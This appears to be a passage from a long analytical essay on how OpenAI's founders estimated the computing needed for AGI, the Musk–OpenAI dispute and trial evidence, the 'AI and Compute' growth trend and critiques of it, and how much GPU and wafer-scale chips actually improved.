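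Data Center Dynamics found it unclear how far the talks got, and the deal seems to have fallen through. OpenAI still wanted special hardware. In a New Year's Day 2018 message listed by The Verge, Sutskever thanked Musk for pushing OpenAI to build its own. At the end of that month, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had to build custom AI hardware and a massive data centre within three years.

Brockman had a financial stake in the Cerebras plan. The Indian Express reported that he admitted at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that he had owned Cerebras shares at times when OpenAI was planning large purchases of its chips, and that he had argued for an acquisition or merger. He said he had told colleagues about the shares but had not told Musk directly. Glitchwire, an unsigned website and so a weak source, reported that he and Altman both invested in 2017 and that Brockman called the planned chips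 "the compute we thought we were going to need". His shares are a reason to discount his enthusiasm for Cerebras, but they matter less for the $10 billion figure, which Sutskever gave as the price of AGI on whatever hardware turned out to be best.

### From a hardware budget to "billions per year"

A non-profit cannot sell shares, so OpenAI could not offer investors a return. On 13 July, the conversation about merging with a chip company turned to OpenAI's legal form. Brockman recorded that Musk thought a non-profit had been right at the start but might no longer be. A week later, after Musk forwarded an article on China's plans for AI, Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company for AI research and hardware in 2018, and later a government project.

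On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step. By the end of the month, according to Zilis's notes, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. Seven weeks earlier, Sutskever had asked for $12 million of equipment. Zilis suggested a first round of $200 million to $1 billion.

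Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in 2017. Buying $10 billion of hardware would have cost more than 300 times as much.

The talks failed over control. OpenAI says Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever told him that the terms could give him absolute power over an AGI, and Musk broke off the discussions. In August, he had already told his money manager to keep withholding his quarterly donation. The Silicon Valley investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations instead.

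The founders then considered other ways to pay for the hardware. Brockman and Sutskever thought OpenAI could raise hundreds of millions in donations if it made a determined effort, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. They also considered selling a digital currency to the public, which Zilis later described as a way for buyers to purchase computing in advance. OpenAI dropped the idea after Musk refused to support it. Musk proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then grow exponentially.

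Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired from OpenAI in June 2017, made the best argument for Tesla. In January 2018, he wrote that DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and might since have doubled. Google's parent company could easily afford this, since it had made a profit of around $20 billion. Karpathy suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and perhaps sufficient. He also thought that OpenAI might be helping Google by publishing its research, because a richer company could copy any new method and run it at a larger scale. The only way he saw to reach Google's level of funding within a decade was to sell self-driving cars and spend the income on AI. Musk agreed and left OpenAI's board in February.

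Altman told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Nine days later, Musk replied that several hundred million dollars would not be enough. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote. He was comparing OpenAI with Google and DeepMind, and he put its chance of staying relevant alongside them at zero without a dramatic change. He did not calculate what an AGI would need. His figure was similar to the one Sutskever's reasoning implied, but he based it on a competitor's budget. It would presumably have been lower if Google had been spending a tenth as much, even though AGI would have required the same computation.

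In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company, controlled by the non-profit, that limited how much investors could earn. OpenAI said publicly that it expected to raise many billions of dollars for cloud computing and staff.

### The evidence from the lawsuit

The emails are better evidence than anyone's memory of 2017 because they predate the lawsuit. But the two sides chose which ones to use, and OpenAI blacked out parts of those it published. Sutskever was also asking Musk, a wealthy donor, for money when he wrote the July email. His figure was high enough to require a new kind of funding but low enough for Musk to imagine raising it. This doesn't make the figure dishonest, but it is a reason to want to see the calculation behind it, which OpenAI has not shown in either of its posts about the dispute.

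OpenAI's account also makes the path from computing costs to a for-profit company look more direct than it was. Musk had doubts about the non-profit before the estimate existed. In November 2015, he suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. In December 2016, according to The Verge, he told associates at his company Neuralink that the non-profit might have been a mistake, because OpenAI lacked urgency and was not on course to catch up with DeepMind. The released emails from 2017 support the claim that computing costs made the question of a for-profit pressing, but they do not show that the founders already agreed at the start of that year that OpenAI would need billions of dollars a year.

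Musk told the court that he had founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had all the money, computers and talent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he did not object to a for-profit arm, but said "the tail shouldn't wag the dog". He said the for-profit would have had a limit on profits and would have closed once someone had worked out AGI. In his view, Altman and Brockman used his donations to build up a charity and then enriched themselves by converting it. They deny this.

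His lawyers had some strong evidence. Fortune (2026) quotes Brockman's note to himself from September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the same month, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. This shows that the need for chips was not their only reason for wanting a company with shares, but that need could still have been real.

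Musk's conduct in 2017 also weakens his case. Geo News' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonise Mars, helped turn OpenAI 'for profit'* reports Brockman's testimony that Musk had pushed for OpenAI to become a for-profit because a charity could not raise enough money to build advanced AI. A surviving document supports this testimony, showing that Musk's wealth manager registered a for-profit company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies on 15 September 2017. OpenAI says this company was to be its new form.

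The trial did little to test the estimate. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and that the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, according to The Information. In May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and she dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors did not have to decide whether AGI required billions of dollars of computing, or how OpenAI's founders had worked that out.

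## 2018 to 2019: the "AI and Compute" trend and the dispute over it

In July 2017, Sutskever predicted that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster each year. Ten months later, his colleagues Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. Faster chips accounted for some of this growth, but most of it came from researchers paying for more chips and using them at once. People soon disagreed about how long that could continue and what it meant for AGI.

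### What Amodei and Hernandez counted

Amodei and Hernandez wanted a number that would track how powerful the best AI models were, so they counted the computation used to train a single model. They chose this over the speed of a single GPU and the capacity of the biggest data centre, which may hold far more chips than one training run can use.

They chose relatively well-known results that had used a lot of computation for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, count 15 systems in the study. The systems include image classifiers, translation and speech systems, and programs that play games.

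As in the AlexNet example, Amodei and Hernandez counted operations when a paper described its network fully, and otherwise estimated the computation from the chips and the training time. For CPUs they assumed a utilisation of 17%, about half their usual figure for GPUs. In most cases they also checked the result with the researchers who had trained the system. They published both calculations for five systems, which the table shows in petaflop/s-days.

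| System | Task | Counting operations | Chips and time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifying photographs | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 2 GPUs, 5.5 days |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 | 8 GPUs, 10 days |
| VGG | Classifying photographs | 0.098 | 0.12 | 4 GPUs, 15 days |
| Deep Speech 2 | Recognising speech | 0.30 | 0.25 | 16 GPUs, 5 days |
| Neural architecture search | Designing an image classifier | 22 | 31 | 800 GPUs, 28 days |

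The two methods never differ by more than about 40%, well within the factor of two to three that Amodei and Hernandez claimed. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the inputs they print for Seq2Seq multiply to 0.13, not 0.085, though even 0.13 is close enough. The comparison also covers only the best-documented systems.

Some of the estimates were rough, such as the one for Google's translation system. Google's researchers had described a training run that used 96 GPUs for nine days, or about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. But the commercial version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed between 10 and 100 times as much computation. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied by 32, the geometric mean of that range, and got 79 petaflop/s-days. The true figure could be three times higher or lower.

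Errors of this size have only a modest effect on the estimated doubling time. If the estimates for the first and last systems were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the growth between them could be as low as 33,000-fold or as high as 2.7-million-fold. Over the five years, the doubling time would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months.

Two choices about what to count are harder to allow for. Amodei and Hernandez treated every addition or multiplication as one operation whatever its precision, so some of the growth came from replacing 32-bit arithmetic with less demanding low-precision arithmetic. They also did not always limit the count to a single model. Their figure of 22 petaflop/s-days for the architecture search covers all 12,800 small networks trained to find a good design. For AlexNet, they counted only the final run and left out the experiments that led to it.

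### Tenfold growth a year, and where it came from

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. According to Carey, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI put the increase at more than 300,000-fold, which is about 18 doublings in five years.

OpenAI's original wording, which AI Impacts preserved, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. It compared this with an 18-month doubling under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially. At the 18-month rate, computation would have grown only 12-fold. OpenAI later changed its doubling time to 3.4 months, the Moore's law doubling time to two years, and the corresponding growth to 7-fold. The original caption gave the fitted value as 3.43 months, so the difference between 3.5 and 3.4 is mostly rounding.

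Amodei and Hernandez divided the history into four eras, according to how many chips researchers could use together.

| Era | Typical hardware for large results | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | GPUs uncommon in machine learning | Results on the chart hard to achieve |
| 2012–2014 | 1–8 GPUs at 1–2 × 10^12 FLOP/s each | 0.001–0.1 |
| 2014–2016 | 10–100 GPUs at 5–10 × 10^12 FLOP/s each | 0.1–10 |
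| 2016–2017 | TPUs, faster connections and more parallel training methods | Up to about 1,900 |

Between 2014 and 2016, splitting each training batch among more GPUs brought diminishing returns. Three methods then raised the number of chips that researchers could use effectively. The first was training with very large batches, as Facebook did on 256 GPUs. The second was architecture search, which could train thousands of candidate networks separately. The third was expert iteration, which was used for AlphaGo Zero. The program searches ahead through possible moves to find better play than its network manages alone, trains the network to imitate that play, and repeats. The practice games can run on many chips at the same time.

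We can use OpenAI's worked examples to separate the effect of better chips from the effect of more chips. The next table compares AlexNet with two later Google projects, the architecture search and the image classifier Xception.

| Compared with AlexNet | Number of chips | Speed per chip | Training time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 30 times | 5.4 times | 5.5 times | 880 times |
| Architecture search | 400 times | 2.7 times | 5.1 times | 5,400 times |

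For the architecture search, faster chips account for about 11% of the growth, measured in doublings. Longer training contributed more than faster chips in both cases. (Both projects ran for about a month, three times longer than the 7 to 10 days that Sutskever thought researchers would tolerate.)

Most of the growth came from buying and running more chips, so the trend could last only as long as someone was willing to pay for each increase. A laboratory with a fixed budget could have kept up if the growth had come from better chips instead. Amodei and Hernandez accepted that cost would eventually stop the trend, but they expected that to take some time. The largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. Many start-ups were also designing chips for AI. Amodei and Hernandez concluded that it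 would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, and that past data could not show how long it would last.

### The slower trend before AlexNet

In November 2019, OpenAI added about ten older systems to its "AI and Compute" analysis, going back to the perceptron of 1959, an early artificial neuron that learned from examples. From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. Swings in enthusiasm and funding for AI over those decades had little visible effect on this trend.

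OpenAI suggested that the slower growth before 2012 resulted from both hardware limits and researchers' unwillingness to spend more on experiments. With a fairly constant budget, the computation researchers could buy would double every two years, so budgets seem to have started growing in 2012.

The older data are sparser, though, and OpenAI aimed only to estimate them to within a factor of ten. The chart has nothing between the perceptron and the neural networks of the late 1980s, so the perceptron alone has a large influence on the slope of the earlier line. Moravec's claim that AI programs ran on machines of about the same speed from 1960 to 1990 could still be true, because a program can use more computation by running for longer.

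### How choosing headline results can steepen a line

A doubling time like OpenAI's comes from plotting the logarithm of each system's training compute against its date and fitting a straight line. The slope is

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the date, y is the logarithm of the computation, and the bars mark averages. The term (t − t̄) means that a system near either end of the period has much more influence than one in the middle.

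Suppose researchers publish one notable result every six months for five years, 11 in all, and the computation they use doubles every six months. Then suppose two of the 11 used 100 times as much computation as that trend implies, because one rich company wanted to win at a famous game.

| Position of the two exceptional results | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|
| No exceptional results | 6.0 months |
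| First two | 13 months |
| Either side of the middle | 6.0 months |
| Last two | 3.9 months |

OpenAI's chart resembles the last row. Its final two points are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both DeepMind board-game programs. DQN, a 2013 DeepMind program that learned Atari games with about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's computation, is near the other end. A low point early in the period also steepens the line. DQN is an odd inclusion, because the chart was meant for results that used a lot of computation.

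OpenAI listed several important results that had used modest computation, but the same rule excluded them from the fit. One was the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Its training took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 16 times as much as AlexNet and a twenty-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero. A line from AlexNet to the transformer has a doubling time of about 14 months. This line is no more representative than OpenAI's, but it shows how much the doubling time depends on which results one chooses.

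Sevilla and colleagues cautioned against fitting trends to record-setting runs, because outliers were likely to dominate such trends. They also repeated the analysis for September 2012 to December 2017 with a larger set of systems.

| Systems included | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8–6.2 months |
| Excluding unusually large ones | 24 | 4.5 months | 3.2–7.8 months |
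| Unusually large ones only, from September 2015 | 7 | 3.0 months | 2.1–3.5 months |

Doubling the number of systems barely changed OpenAI's result, so Amodei and Hernandez had not just picked a misleading set of 15. Removing the largest systems lengthened the doubling time by about a fifth, a much smaller effect than in the invented example. The intervals are more worrying, because a doubling time of 2.8 months means growth of nearly 20-fold a year, while 6.2 months means less than 4-fold. OpenAI gave a single figure of 3.4 months, with no indication of that range. Later fits over longer periods produced slower growth rates.

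Sevilla and colleagues preferred the explanation that large companies began a separate series of very expensive projects in late 2015, and that OpenAI's trend line mixes these with everyone else's projects, which grew at an ordinary rate. They were not confident in this division and conceded that they first chose the large systems by eye.

Selecting the largest runs is still reasonable for estimating when the best-funded laboratory could train a general system. But a trend line through a few exceptional projects depends on what one or two companies decided to spend, so it is a poor guide to what they will spend next.

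### Carey's limit on spending

In July 2018, Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. His estimate depended on what the largest experiment already cost, how fast that cost was rising, and the most anyone would pay.

At a doubling time of 3.5 months, computation grows tenfold in 0.97 years. Carey used two trends for price-performance. The long-run trend was tenfold growth every 4 years. The recent trend was slower, and AI Impacts put it at tenfold every 10 to 16 years, from which Carey took 12. Pilz and colleagues later found that price-performance for AI accelerators doubled every two years, or grew tenfold in 6.6 years, which is between the two trends. Cost grows at the growth rate of computation minus that of price-performance, and Carey concluded that the largest experiment was becoming ten times more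 expensive every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

His formula contains a small mistake. It uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, when it is the number of years per tenfold increase. Corrected, the calculation is

1 ÷ (1/0.97 − 1/12) = 1.05 years, or 1 ÷ (1/0.97 − 1/4) = 1.28 years.

The error is small only because 0.97 is so close to 1.

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments, at about $10 million. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said that its hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used the same machines. Renting TPUs for the final run at Google's public price would also have cost $35 million, by an estimate Carey cited, and he guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that. The rental estimate may be too high. A TPU board running at a third of its peak speed provided about 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar in 2018, and at that rate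 AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP would have cost about $4.9 million. The cost of AlphaGo Zero has little effect on the estimate of how long the trend could last. If the true cost was $1 million, the trend could last only a little over a year longer.

Carey assumed that a company would spend at most $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. He assumed that the US government would spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of annual GDP, which is about the share that the Manhattan Project cost in its time. He also considered a case in which specialised chips made computation 1,000 times cheaper than the usual trend would.

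| Who pays | Ceiling | Carey's estimate | With the formula corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private company | $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
| US government | $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| US government, with chips 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 8.2–10.2 years | 7.7–9.3 years |

Carey rounded his figures and concluded that the trend could continue for at most 3.5 to 10 more years. Sustaining it for much longer would require the economy to grow tenfold or more every year. He stressed that spending could level off much earlier if AI research proved less profitable than investors hoped.

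Raising the spending limit tenfold, from a company's budget to a government's, extends the trend by only 12 to 15 months. The growth rate matters more. If computation doubled every 4.5 months, the figure Sevilla and colleagues obtained when they excluded the largest systems, a private company could keep up for about 4.6 to 6 years.

### What the trend would reach before the money ran out

Carey then compared the trend with three amounts of computation that might be enough for AGI. Two come from the older estimates of brains and evolution. He based the third on AlphaGo Zero, which played about 2.5 million games before it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. At an hour a game, a person would need almost 300 years to play that many. If AI learns this slowly in general, it might need as much computation as a brain performs in 300 years, instead of 18.

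The times in the table assume a 3.5-month doubling from July 2018, whether or not anyone could pay.

| Milestone | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood, lowest brain estimate | 200 | 2 × 10^22 | Already passed |
| Childhood, median brain estimate | 7 million | 6 × 10^26 | 3.4 years |
| 300 years at the median brain estimate | 100 million | 9 × 10^27 | 4.6 years |
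| Childhood, highest brain estimate | 7 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^33 | 10.2 years |
| Evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | 18–27 years |

With Carey's starting cost and price trends, reaching the median childhood estimate would cost between $5 billion and $18 billion, just within his limit for a company. The 300-year milestone would cost $40 billion to $230 billion, which only a government might be able to afford. No one could afford the computation in the evolution estimates.

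Carey described his median of 10^18 FLOP/s as a brain simulated with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. But the figures he multiplied, 10^11 neurons at 1.2 million operations a second each, give only 1.2 × 10^17. With that value, the trend would reach the childhood milestone about 11 months earlier. He also said the highest estimate was unreachable within ten years, although the most generous version of his projection falls only about 15% short of it. Neither discrepancy matters much, because estimates of the brain's speed differ by a factor of more than 10^11.

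He guessed that AGI would take less computation than the evolution milestone, because human designers would supply most of the algorithm. He could not say whether it would take more or less than the 300-year milestone. It might take more, because general intelligence should need more varied experience than Go does. But it might take less, because simulating a brain may waste much of the computation, and because AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, while the original AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, needed only about a tenth as many games.

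Carey also offered a simpler test. If the trend lasted another six years, the largest system would be as far beyond AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was beyond AlexNet. Anyone who thought AGI was further beyond AlphaGo Zero than that should expect it to take more than six years.

Carey gave too little attention to the first row of the table. Training AlphaGo Zero had used nine times as much computation as the lowest estimate for a human childhood, yet the system could only play Go. Either that estimate is too low, or computation on this scale is not enough for general AI without a better algorithm and much broader experience.

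### Brockman's case to Congress

Greg Brockman gave the most public version of the optimistic argument to two House subcommittees on 26 June 2018. He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and argued that nobody could confidently rule out its arriving sooner than most people expected.

In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman bases his argument on the data, computation and algorithms that he says AI depends on. He said data was becoming less of a constraint because new systems could learn from ordinary text without human labels, or generate their own experience. OpenAI's Dota 2 program, for example, played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. Computation was doubling every 3.5 months. Neural networks, an algorithmic idea from the 1980s, kept matching more human abilities as people ran them on faster computers,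 but he did not know whether they would lead to AGI. The day before the hearing, in VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), he had said that researchers were "in a bit of a fog" about whether their simple ideas were the right ones.

Brockman made a stronger forecast about computation in his spoken testimony than in his written testimony. He wrote that existing technology allowed "substantial increases" each year for at least five years. He told the committee that OpenAI expected the 3.5-month doubling itself to continue for five years, without any breakthrough such as quantum computing. According to the transcript, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he also said that if a phone battery that lasts a day had improved as fast as AI computation since 2012, it would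 last 800 years, and after another five years it would last 100 million years.

That second step is a 125,000-fold increase, which would take computation from AlphaGo Zero's level to about 230 million petaflop/s-days, or 2 × 10^28 FLOP, by the middle of 2023. On Carey's assumptions about cost and price-performance, an experiment of that size would cost between $70 billion and $480 billion. Carey called the forecast bold because companies would have dropped out before the five years were over and a government could continue for at most about one more year.

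Brockman did not address this problem in his testimony to Congress. *AI and compute* had named willingness to pay as one of the two main causes of the growth, but he said the growth came partly from faster computers and partly from learning to use many at once. To support the forecast, he said OpenAI was following more than 45 start-ups building AI hardware. New chips could make the trend cheaper, but by Carey's calculation even a 1,000-fold improvement over the usual rate would extend it by only three to four years. OpenAI also had an interest in being believed, since nine months later it created a company to raise billions of dollars for computing.

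Tim Persons told the hearing that general AI was unlikely for decades, if it ever came. He was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress. When Daniel Lipinski, a congressman from Illinois, asked about the disagreement, Persons replied that the problems were extremely complex and that nobody had properly defined intelligence. Neither point shows when general AI might arrive, and researchers had built good image classifiers without a definition of vision. Persons offered less evidence than Brockman, who had a measurement, though it covered only one of his three ingredients.

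A few months later, in *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*, Brockman (2018) attributed OpenAI's recent results to simple ideas combined with a great deal of computation. In 2019, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI explainability and reasoning should inform future AI models*, he called the growth in computation the most important driver of AI progress over the previous seven years.

### Garfinkel's opposite reading

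Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's at Oxford, argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that if Brockman was right about that, the trend might be bad news for anyone hoping for rapid progress. Because computation had grown faster than people realised, he inferred that each increase must have achieved less than they thought, and that the growth, which is expensive, must be closer to its end than they thought. He concluded that progress should slow down fairly soon, while AI was still disappointingly far from human ability.

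Some arithmetic makes the first inference clearer. Suppose someone in early 2018 had been impressed by AI's progress since 2012 and assumed that computation had followed Moore's law. They would have credited the progress to a 7-fold increase, or 2.8 doublings. The real increase was 300,000-fold, or 18.2 doublings, so each doubling had bought about 15% of what they supposed. If spending then stopped rising and computation doubled only every two years, progress from this source would be seven times slower. (This assumes that each doubling contributes equally, which nobody had established.)

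Garfinkel thought the pessimistic reading was the usual one in other fields. When the cost of developing drugs rises exponentially and the number of new drugs does not, people in the industry worry. Economists draw similar conclusions about farming and chip design. He wanted to know why AI should be different.

Unlike the drug industry, which can count new drugs, AI had no agreed measure of output, so nobody could calculate its return on computation in the same way. The 300,000-fold increase is between AlexNet, which classifies photographs, and a program that plays Go. ResNet, another image classifier on OpenAI's chart, improved greatly on AlexNet at the same task with only about 20 times as much computation (0.117 petaflop/s-days). Dividing all of AI's progress by 300,000 therefore understates what extra computation had achieved on some tasks, and it gives no figure for general ability.

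The first inference also depends on what people believed beforehand. Someone who already knew that laboratories were using hundreds of GPUs had nothing to revise. Someone without a firm view of how capable AI was could conclude that it was more advanced than they had thought, rather than that computation was less useful.

The second inference is harder to reject, because Carey's calculation supports it and Amodei and Hernandez agreed that cost would eventually limit the trend. Brockman's remark about five years is also consistent with it, since he was talking about what might happen before growth ended.

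Garfinkel saw that an optimist could reply by arguing for a threshold of computation. The optimist would have to estimate the computation needed to match a brain, show that it will become available before growth stops, and show that having it is nearly sufficient to train a system that can do much of what people do. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing at once. Carey's milestones provide rough versions of the first two. The main evidence for the third was the success of neural networks on separate tasks such as image recognition, translation and games. Systems could learn Go and Dota 2 well from self-play because a computer can simulate those games perfectly. Nobody had a simulator for starting a company or writing a book, which Brockman gave as examples of what an AGI would do.

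Even with a threshold, Garfinkel argued, faster growth mostly affects when AGI would arrive, not whether it would arrive during the boom. If a company will spend at most $20 billion, it can buy roughly the same amount of computation however quickly it reaches that limit. Reaching it sooner buys less, because chips have had less time to improve.

On Carey's figures, $20 billion would buy between 7 million and 42 million petaflop/s-days when a company reached the limit. His median estimate for a childhood is about 7 million. A factor of two in the cost of chips or the size of the budget could therefore decide whether the boom reached that milestone, and neither could be predicted from the trend OpenAI had measured. Garfinkel added that this might be the wrong trend to watch, since it described only the richest projects. If progress depended more on what a typical talented researcher could use,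 as the transformer's 0.089 petaflop/s-days suggested, growth in the largest projects' computation would be weak evidence of how soon AGI would come.

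## 2018 to 2020: what the new chips and cloud agreements delivered

Carey's spending limit would have mattered much less if chips had improved tenfold a year, as Sutskever forecast in July 2017. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, which most laboratories used, show how much chips actually improved.

### Four generations of GPU

AIwire (2016) described the P100 in April 2016, and *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* (Smith, 2017) reported the announcement of the V100 in May 2017. NVIDIA (2020) compared both with the new A100, and NVIDIA (2022) introduced the H100. The table gives each chip's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. For the V100, A100 and H100, this is the speed of special circuits for multiplying matrices.

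| GPU | Announced | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 16 GB | 720 GB/s | 29 |
| V100 | May 2017 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 16 or 32 GB | 900 GB/s | 139 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 40 GB | 1,555 GB/s | 201 |
| H100 | March 2022 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 295 |

For the H100, I have used the speed Lockwood gives, 989.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. NVIDIA's current specifications list twice as much, 1,979 × 10^12. That figure includes a shortcut in which the chip skips two of every four weights because they are zero. NVIDIA recommended this shortcut for running trained models, but in 2020 it described using it to speed up training as an active area of research.

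Peak speed rose 47-fold in just under six years, or about 1.9 times a year, but growth was slower for most of the forecast period. NVIDIA had already announced the V100 when Sutskever wrote. The A100 came three years after the V100 and was 2.5 times faster, while the forecast of tenfold growth a year implied 1,000 times. The H100 came nearly five years after the V100 and was 7.9 times faster, while the forecast implied more than 70,000 times. Including the H100's 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles its speed, raises the gain to 16 times.

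Sutskever wrote two months after the largest jump in the table, which looked even larger in NVIDIA's marketing. Larkin (2018), in *NVIDIA Volta Architecture*, put the gain from the P100 to the V100 at 6 times for running models but 12 times for training. The extra factor of two seems to come from comparing the V100 at 16 bits with the P100 at 32 bits, the precision most people then used for training. Projecting that gain forward one year would have given roughly tenfold growth. This is only a guess at where Sutskever's number came from, because OpenAI has not published his reasoning.

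### Where the speed came from

Speed increases 187-fold from the P100 at 32 bits to the H100 at 8 bits, the largest gain possible without assuming that some weights are zero. The published speeds split this gain into four steps.

| Step | Peak FLOP/s afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| P100, ordinary circuits, 32-bit | 1.06 × 10^13 | |
| H100, ordinary circuits, 32-bit | 6.7 × 10^13 | 6.3 times |
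| Change to 16-bit numbers | 1.34 × 10^14 | 2 times |
| Use the matrix circuits | 9.9 × 10^14 | 7.4 times |
| Change to 8-bit numbers | 1.98 × 10^15 | 2 times |

Lower precision and matrix circuits together account for a factor of 30. Smaller transistors contributed mostly to the first step, though the two steps overlap somewhat because the matrix circuits need transistors too. The H100 has 80 billion transistors to the P100's 15.3 billion, but it is a third larger, so the number per square millimetre rose only 3.9-fold. The H100 also draws up to 700 watts, compared with 300 for the P100, so while 16-bit speed rose 47-fold, speed per watt rose 20-fold.

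Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, made a similar breakdown over a longer period in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). He counted a 1,000-fold gain in ten years in the speed at which a single chip runs models. He attributed 16-fold to simpler number formats, 12.5-fold to more complex instructions, 2-fold to skipping zeros, and only 2.5-fold to better manufacturing. Manufacturing alone would have raised speed by about 10% a year.

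The instructions matter because a processor uses energy to fetch and decode each one and to collect the numbers it needs. Dally put this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. A matrix instruction has the same overhead but uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, so the overhead is only about a quarter of the arithmetic energy.

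Removing the remaining overhead would save at most another fifth of the energy. Number formats have a similar limit, since halving 8-bit numbers twice would leave only 2 bits for each one. Dally was more hopeful and expected further gains from new number formats, more zeros in the models and better memory circuits, according to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*. But even the 1,000-fold gain over a decade that he described averages only a doubling each year.

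Peak speeds could understate progress if real programs came closer to the peak over time. Dally's slides include results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times actual training runs. In the most favourable result, H100s trained a model 6.7 times faster than A100s had in their first results two and a half years earlier. That is about 2.1 times a year, far below tenfold, even with software improvements included. Better software alone had made the same A100s up to 2.5 times faster.

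The forecast was less accurate for performance per dollar. NVIDIA launched its eight-GPU V100 server at $149,000 in 2017 and the A100 successor at $199,000 in 2020. Peak speed per dollar improved less than twofold in those three years.

Memory bandwidth also lagged behind computing speed, rising less than fivefold from the P100 to the H100. A program therefore has to do ten times as many operations with each byte it fetches to keep the newer chip busy. Multiplying large matrices takes enough operations per byte to do this, but other calculations leave most of the new circuits idle.

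### A chip the size of a wafer

In August 2019, Cerebras, the start-up that OpenAI had considered merging with, announced a chip designed to address the memory problem (Cerebras, 2019). The Wafer Scale Engine was a single chip of 46,225 square millimetres, 56.7 times the area of a V100, with 1.2 trillion transistors and 400,000 processor cores.

*Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (Rocki, Van Essendelft and colleagues, 2020) explains how the processor works. Wires connect the wafer's 84 identical chips across the gaps between them. In the system tested, each of about 380,000 cores had its own 48 kilobytes of memory and a router connecting it to its four neighbours. The cores shared no memory, so they did not have to compete for access to it.

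Each core on the wafer can read 16 bytes and write 8 bytes per clock cycle while performing up to eight operations. That is three bytes per operation, whereas a V100 has to perform 139 operations per byte. Relative to its arithmetic speed, the wafer therefore has about 400 times as much memory bandwidth as the V100. Messages between neighbouring cores take about a nanosecond and stay on the wafer.

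Cerebras promised hundreds or thousands of times the performance of existing hardware, and wrote that networks that had taken months to train could train in minutes. It based part of this claim on skipping zeros. It said that 50–98% of the numbers in neural-network data are often zero, and that its cores skip them while a GPU multiplies them.

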